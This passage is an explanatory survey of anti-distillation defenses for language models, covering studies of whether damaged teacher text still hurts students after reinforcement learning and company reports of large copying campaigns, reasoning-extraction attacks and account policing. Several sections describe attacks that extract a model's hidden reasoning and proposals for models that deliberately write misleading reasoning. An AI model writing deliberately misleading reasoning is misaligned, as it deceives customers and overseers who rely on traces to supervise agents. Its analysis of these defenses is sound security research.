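It is harder to predict how well these attacks would work against CALA, which at moderate strength leaves fewer obvious faults to delete. If the text is poor training data because the teacher has adopted a small model's weaker reasoning, a paraphraser that preserves the content will preserve the weakness too. The partial success of the perplexity filter suggests that some replies are damaged much more than others, and a copier could exploit this by reweighting the replies without having to recognize the damage.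 Dao and colleagues list paraphrasing and attacks that use a verifier to select traces as open questions. Tests of both could start from text they have already generated.

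## Does the harm survive further training of the student?

A copier can also leave the saved text as it is and keep training the student after distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers have tested defenses too early in the student's training. In every earlier study they know of, including the work of Allouah and colleagues on copiers who reweight their data, researchers scored the student straight after distillation. A company that wants a strong model would go on to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did when it trained R1.

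This stage works like the reinforcement fine-tuning of teachers, except that the student writes the solutions and the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Each solution is again scored relative to the others for the same problem, so if all of them are wrong, every score is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem. This stage doesn't use the teacher's text directly, so the text can affect it only through what the student has already learned.

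Javaheri and colleagues trained students by distillation, by reinforcement learning, and by one after the other. These are average accuracies, in percent, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva Math, which also draws on the MATH competition problems:

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
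| Qwen2.5, 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemma, 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

The argument requires only that using both distillation and reinforcement learning beats distillation alone, which is compatible with other teams' finding that distillation beats reinforcement learning. A copier who would have used reinforcement learning anyway gains only the difference between the last two columns. That difference is more than 6 points for the Llama and Gemma students, but about 1 point or less for the Qwen students, so a defense could take very little away from a copier training a Qwen student.

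### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose two students attempt the same two problems. Student A always solves one and never solves the other, so its accuracy is 50%. Student B solves each problem 30% of the time, so its accuracy is only 30%, but it has a 94% chance of solving any given problem at least once in eight attempts. Reinforcement learning can therefore reinforce student B's correct solutions to both problems and could bring its accuracy close to 100%, while student A stays at 50%.

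Researchers measure this potential with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. In the example, pass@8 is 50% for student A and 94% for student B. A defense that lowers pass@1 but leaves pass@k high for large k may do the student no lasting harm.

Distillation tends to raise pass@k at large k, while reinforcement learning mainly raises accuracy. Suppose a teacher solves half of its quadratic equations by factoring and half by completing the square. A student that gives completing the square a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 every time that method appears in the training text. Distillation therefore pushes the student to cover both methods, even if it makes more mistakes at first. In reinforcement learning, a student that always factors correctly gets the full reward even if it never completes the square.

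Javaheri and colleagues express the same contrast in terms of KL divergence. Distillation minimizes the divergence with the teacher's distribution as the first argument, which heavily penalizes a student for missing anything the teacher writes. They prove that a common form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to minimizing the divergence in the other direction, with a hypothetical teacher that strongly favors correct answers. They offer this only as a speculative explanation for the pass@k results.

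More direct evidence comes from *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025). They sampled 256 solutions per problem from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and grouped similar ones. Distillation added new kinds of correct solution but left many wrong kinds. Reinforcement learning removed most of the wrong kinds, along with some correct ones. The pattern held in both mathematics and programming. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that a model distilled from R1 had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model, whereas the base model's abilities limited what reinforcement learning could achieve.

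### A defense that failed on one student and lasted on another

Javaheri and colleagues chose antidistillation sampling, which favors tokens that would harm a proxy student, as their case study. The teacher was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used three strengths, which lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. These are the student's average scores on the same three tests, in percent:

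| Text used for distillation | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 |
| Undefended teacher | 38.0 | 40.6 |
| Teacher loses 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 |
| Teacher loses 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Teacher loses 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 |

The middle setting removed more than half of the student's gain from distillation, but after reinforcement learning that student scored slightly higher than the clean student. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it also weakened the teacher so much that one that had solved 60% of its problems would have solved about 8%.

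The benefit of distillation disappeared along with the harm. Training on the undefended teacher's text left the student only 0.3 points ahead of one that had never seen the teacher. In the earlier comparison, the same combination of student and teacher reached 41.6% after both kinds of training, so a difference of a point between runs means little. On Minerva Math, the student trained on undefended text kept a 2.5-point lead over the undistilled one, but on GSM8K it trailed by 2.9. The experiment clearly shows that a score taken straight after distillation can mislead, but it can't establish whether antidistillation sampling protects anything valuable, because this student gained almost nothing even from undefended text.

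Llama-3.2-3B is a better subject because distillation gives it a more lasting advantage. Javaheri and colleagues repeated the test on this student with a larger teacher, and report the results in an appendix:

| Text used for distillation | After distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Undefended teacher | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher loses 10% | 17.1 | 22.3 |
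| Teacher loses 30% | 14.0 | 21.4 |

Here the harm survived and grew. The milder setting lowered the student's score by 1.4 points after distillation and by 5.6 after reinforcement learning. Both students trained on defended text also finished below the undistilled student, so the defense removed the copier's entire gain. That last comparison may not be fair, because the undistilled student's scores are identical to those in the main experiment, where it trained on easier problems than the other students did in this test.

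Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling sometimes works, but suggest that the students may have done worse only because their teacher was less accurate. Training a student on an undefended teacher made equally inaccurate by a higher sampling temperature would settle the question. A higher temperature did not hurt students in the original tests of antidistillation sampling, which counts against this explanation, though those students were not trained with reinforcement learning. Their practical objection is stronger, because weaker settings did not hurt the Llama student even before reinforcement learning, and few providers would give up a tenth of their model's accuracy.

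The contrast between the two students fits a wider pattern. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Their Qwen3 model reached about the same final score regardless of how much text they had fine-tuned it on. With a Mistral model, much of the difference due to the amount of text remained after reinforcement learning. For a Llama model, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out solutions were better predictors. A defender could measure both right after distillation, which takes much less compute than training every test student with reinforcement learning.

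### How good does the first text have to be?

Later evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make up for extremely bad training text. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into GSM8K solutions in 360 ways and fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, on each version. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was correct. The average score fell from 43.6% with clean solutions to 13.8% when every solution contained an error. After reinforcement learning, all the students scored about 60%, and the worst was only 1.8 points behind the one trained on clean solutions.

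Eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, gave a still better result. A student that began with these reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for one that began with thousands of correct solutions and 35.0% for one with no fine-tuning. The examples taught the student how to lay out its working and answer, and it learned the rest through reinforcement learning. Because the scoring program accepted only one exact answer format, some of the gain over 35.0% may come from formatting.

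This result weakens the case for any defense that relies on false details, but it also means that good solutions helped the student no more than nonsense did. GSM8K is easy enough for a small model to find many solutions by itself, so someone copying a model for such problems has little reason to query an expensive teacher. The result doesn't show what happens when the teacher's text contains methods that the student would not discover by itself.

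*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) suggests that a lasting defense might have to damage useful reasoning habits, such as backtracking. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, it compared students first trained on correct solutions with students first trained on wrong solutions that still showed these habits. Both did equally well after reinforcement learning. Two of the editing defenses, PART and TARS, remove traces of such habits, but whether their effects outlast reinforcement learning is an open question. A copier could also teach the same habits with text from an open model.

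At a larger scale, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning shrank the gap between two distilled 7-billion-parameter models on a mathematics competition from 6.6 points to 1.6. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that more than 20 steps of fine-tuning on general instructions substantially lowered what a model later achieved through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning text wasn't designed to cause harm, so a defender might be able to do more damage on purpose.

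### Approximate reasoning can be enough

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether approximate traces, rebuilt from the kind of summary and answer that commercial services show, could replace the full ones. With an open model as the teacher, Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.8% after distillation on full traces and 14.9% after distillation on rebuilt ones. After reinforcement learning, the rebuilt traces were about as good on the harder tests:

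| Text used for distillation | Minerva Math | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 14.8 | 40.7 |
| Full traces | 23.6 | 19.4 | 48.7 |
| Rebuilt traces | 22.5 | 21.0 | 36.7 |

Javaheri and colleagues leave GSM8K out of their main comparison because someone copying a model would mostly care about hard problems. On GSM8K, the student trained on rebuilt traces did worse than it did without distillation, although a second round of both kinds of training closed the gap. Results on the harder tests were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The student gained nothing lasting from the summaries alone, or from solutions written without access to them. The useful information therefore came from the summaries, but the student needed it written out as worked reasoning. The researchers disclosed their findings to the companies before publishing.

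Javaheri and colleagues conclude from this that any defense will probably fail if its output contains enough information to reconstruct approximate reasoning. Training on the rebuilt traces only has to get the student to solve a problem some of the time, because reinforcement learning can then make it reliable. A provider could leave out more, but a mathematician who asks for a proof needs its steps just as someone copying the model does.

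### What this means for trained-in defenses

Javaheri and colleagues did not test DOGe, CALA or a teacher fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. Antidistillation sampling is similar enough to suggest what might happen with them, but the three methods damage the text in different ways.

DOGe's damage looks the easiest to undo. A student that has learned to repeat itself, switch languages or never finish gets no reward for those replies, so reinforcement learning should quickly discourage them. The 39-point loss on CommonsenseQA, where the student probably often gave no readable answer, may therefore be among the least durable results.

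The students of reinforcement fine-tuned teachers suffered deeper harm. On moderately hard BigMath problems, *Distillation Traps and Guards* reports that the Gemma student's pass@16 was 67.4% before distillation, 76.5% after learning from the original teacher, and 33.9% after learning from the undistillable one. The Qwen student's pass@16 fell from 69.0% before distillation to 38.0% after learning from the undistillable teacher. Reinforcement learning with sixteen attempts per problem would therefore start with no correct solution to about two-thirds of the problems. However, many of these students reached the right answer and then changed it, and the reward would directly discourage that habit. They also learned from the teacher's probabilities rather than its text.

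CALA's lasting effect is the hardest to predict. If it works mainly by making the teacher write like a weaker model, the text may lack the methods that made the teacher worth copying. Reinforcement learning can't restore a method the student never finds, so some of the protection could last. But most of CALA's replies at mild settings still contain valid solutions, and those may be enough for the student. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* came out a month after Javaheri and colleagues' paper but still assumes a copier who trains only by imitating the text.

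The argument for testing after reinforcement learning is most convincing for mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers or run tests. The argument also assumes that the student sometimes succeeds. If a defense lowers the success rate on a problem from 50% to 20%, eight attempts still have an 83% chance of including a correct solution. If it lowers the rate from 5% to zero, reinforcement learning has no correct solutions to reinforce. The hardest problems, for which a copier most needs a frontier model, are more like the second case.

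The undistillable teachers also harmed students at open-ended writing, which has no answer key. On Dolly, a set of general instructions, a scoring model gave the Gemma student 0.694 after it learned from the original teacher and 0.252 after it learned from the undistillable one. A copier could use such a model in place of an answer key to supply the reward, but the student might learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes instead of writing better. Javaheri and colleagues cite reports of companies using a commercial model as the grader for their own reinforcement learning. A defense that only alters reasoning traces would not prevent this.

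It is also uncertain whether these results hold for larger students. The students that Javaheri and colleagues trained with both methods had at most 3 billion parameters, while a serious copier's model might have hundreds of times as many. A larger student might find more solutions without help, which would reduce both the value of the teacher's text and the harm from a defense. Because reinforcement learning is the most expensive part of this kind of training, a defense that doesn't change the final score could still be useful if it makes the copier pay for much more of it. The experiments compare final scores and don't measure that extra cost.

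### Acting on batches of queries

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that altering replies one at a time can stop copying, because a single question about a theorem looks the same whoever sends it. They make an exception for refusing requests in a dangerous field such as cybersecurity, where the loss to ordinary users may be worth it. For everything else, they propose batch-level defenses, which look for patterns across many related queries. These might also catch people who use a model as a grader or run automated searches for prompts that get past its safeguards.

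They don't offer a working design. Copiers spread their queries over many accounts and locations, so a provider first has to recognize which queries belong together. Public reports suggest that providers have mostly done this after the copier already had the text, but a useful system would have to do it in real time.

A provider could still switch on the trained-in methods only for accounts whose batches look suspicious. But this needs a detector that misses very little, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay found with style steering.

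## Do model providers train their models this way?

No provider has said publicly that it trains a model so that student models learn badly from its text. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described their defenses against copying in some detail. They hide most of the model's reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts behind them. US government agencies also want companies to subtly alter their replies to suspected copiers.

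### The copying that companies report

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a single account might not stand out. The pattern was easier to see across accounts, where variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

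Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The company says the laboratories bought access from resellers, who spread the requests over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

The copiers wanted more than worked solutions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply rewards for reinforcement learning, and copiers have commercial models write large numbers of tasks for student models to practice on. Misleading reasoning would not spoil the grades or the tasks.

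Other companies made similar reports that month. Google described an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, as Lawfare notes. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions.

On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign that targeted the reasoning it hides from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July and stresses that the operators did not break the company's encryption or get into its databases or stored conversations. *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on the two busiest days, 24 and 25 July. These figures include failed attempts.

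The same month, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories that Anthropic had named. The agencies say that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy.

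These are accusations, and outsiders can check little of the evidence. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses, request records and information from industry partners, but its post includes neither the records nor a reply from the laboratories. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot AI without offering hard evidence. The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025.

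Even an accurate count of exchanges is weak evidence of how much the copiers' models improved. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls quantity a crude measure, because using another model's output to improve a student takes research. Text from a particular teacher sometimes makes a student worse, even when no one has tampered with the text.

### Hiding the reasoning and policing the accounts

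Both companies show customers a summary instead of the raw reasoning trace, and both have tested how much this hinders copying. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on a Chinese financial news site, reports that in Anthropic's test, a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summarized traces scored 71.8%. This 8.6-point difference is about as large as the losses caused by the editing method PART, though the students and tests were different. How much of the student's gain it represents depends on the student's score before training.

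OpenAI trained two copies of one model on coding and defensive security work by a teacher of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. One copy learned from summaries and the other from full traces, and both then had a small amount of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores, in percent, on two security tests when the students could use about 520,000 tokens:

| Test | Stage | Summaries | Full traces |
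|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Full traces still had an advantage after reinforcement learning here, though it grew on one test and shrank on the other. But with a budget of only about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, at 18.0% against 13.6%. Perhaps the student trained on full traces had learned to reason at length and ran out of tokens. Also, the copier in both companies' comparisons trains on the summaries as they are, whereas Javaheri and colleagues got lasting gains by first expanding summaries into approximate traces.

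Hiding the trace works only if the model doesn't reveal it, so both companies run classifiers, smaller models that detect and block attempts to extract the reasoning. The companies also search for groups of accounts that act together. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and Anthropic has closed tens of thousands in all, some within two hours of their first attempt. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which copiers had often exploited. OpenAI now requires resellers to get approval before connecting other people directly to its models.

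Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports that the new measures have cut the data copiers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company describing the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic calls the evidence early. The figure covers only the extraction Anthropic detects on its own platform, although copiers have also used Claude through other companies' cloud services. It also excludes the answers and summaries that copiers still receive.

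These measures cause some problems for honest customers. Anthropic says its classifiers block fewer than one legitimate request in a thousand, but it charges for blocked requests. OpenAI has not published its rate of wrongful blocks. Both companies also limit how developers can edit earlier parts of a conversation, so some developers have had to change their software. Such an edit can make OpenAI's newer models discard their earlier reasoning and start again, which takes more time and money and sometimes gives a worse answer.

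Anthropic also says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers, whose requests amounted to trillions of tokens. It warns that copiers can move to a less protected model if other providers don't take similar steps.

### Does any of this change what the model writes?

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from 20 November, lists model training as one part of its defense. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for its hidden reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. This aim differs from DOGe's and CALA's, because the text the model does write is supposed to remain as useful as before, even for training a copy.

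In OpenAI's own tests, attacks extracted the reasoning behind an earlier answer 54.0% of the time on average with GPT-6 Astra's original defenses and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra's. For reasoning about the current question, the average fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The model, its training and the surrounding classifiers all changed between the two tests, so these figures don't measure the effect of the training alone.

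Anthropic has come closer to announcing something like training models to resist distillation. In February it said it was developing safeguards in its products, its API and its models to make their outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making them worse for legitimate customers. These are almost exactly the goals that Li and colleagues set for DOGe. But a safeguard in the model could mean many things, including training it to refuse certain requests, and Anthropic did not say which it meant. The defenses it described in October restrict access to reasoning, block attempts to extract it and make repeated attempts expensive, but none of them involves training Claude to write text that misleads student models.

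The summaries are therefore the closest deployed equivalent of methods that edit a finished reply. They reduce what a student model can learn by leaving information out, and they needn't contain anything false or confusing. The companies' tests on student models compare these summaries with full traces, but don't include a teacher trained to produce text that is harder to learn from.

However, providers' silence is weak evidence that none of them are doing it. A provider that altered its replies would have good reason not to say so, because copiers would then know to look for the changes.

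### Would it make sense to start?

The joint advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their responses to suspected copiers to reduce what the copiers gain. It doesn't specify a method, but CALA or Ngo and Chattopadhyay's style steering could work, since a provider can switch either on for chosen accounts.

Altering replies has a clear advantage over blocking them because the copier may not notice. A blocked copier knows at once that the provider has detected the copying, and can use the resellers' networks to switch to another account. If the replies are only slightly worse, the copier may keep paying for them and discover the problem only after training a student model. Even then, the cause may not be obvious, because distillation often goes wrong even when no one has interfered.

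This works only if the changes are hard to see. The agencies say that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, and that their systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. Such checks would presumably catch the repeated phrases and stray foreign words that DOGe produced in some reruns. The copier could then discard the text, clean it or get replies elsewhere, having paid for little more than a test batch. A copier with many accounts could also notice that some get worse answers than others.

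Subtler damage is harder for both copiers and honest customers to notice. A customer whose request Anthropic wrongly blocks can see the problem and complain, but one who wrongly gets misleading reasoning may act on it. The accounts that Anthropic described make such mistakes likely, because the same reseller handled both copiers' requests and those of unrelated customers. A provider that altered every reply to a suspicious network would mislead those customers too, and they might never learn why the model had become less reliable.

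Customers also use reasoning traces to supervise AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little human involvement. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) objects even to hiding traces, because odd reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. Someone who sees it in time can stop the agent from doing damage. Misleading reasoning could be worse than none for this purpose, because it could cause false alarms or hide a real problem. A provider that admitted to using it would also give every customer a reason to doubt the traces they see.

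Some customers have permission to distill, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wants to protect models without discouraging authorized distillation. Providers could give an undefended version to these customers and to their own engineers who make smaller models. They would then have to keep the two versions separate, and serving the defended one by mistake could damage a customer's model or one of their own without anyone noticing.

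DOGe in particular would add little protection for a provider that already hides its raw traces, because it is meant to alter reasoning and leave answers alone. It could still serve as a backup if copiers found a new way to extract hidden traces, since those traces would be poor training data. Customers would not have to read the altered reasoning in the meantime. But the model would still have to reach its own answers through that reasoning, and the provider's staff would lose a reliable record of how it got there. The summaries would also get worse, since the summarizing model would be working from misleading text.
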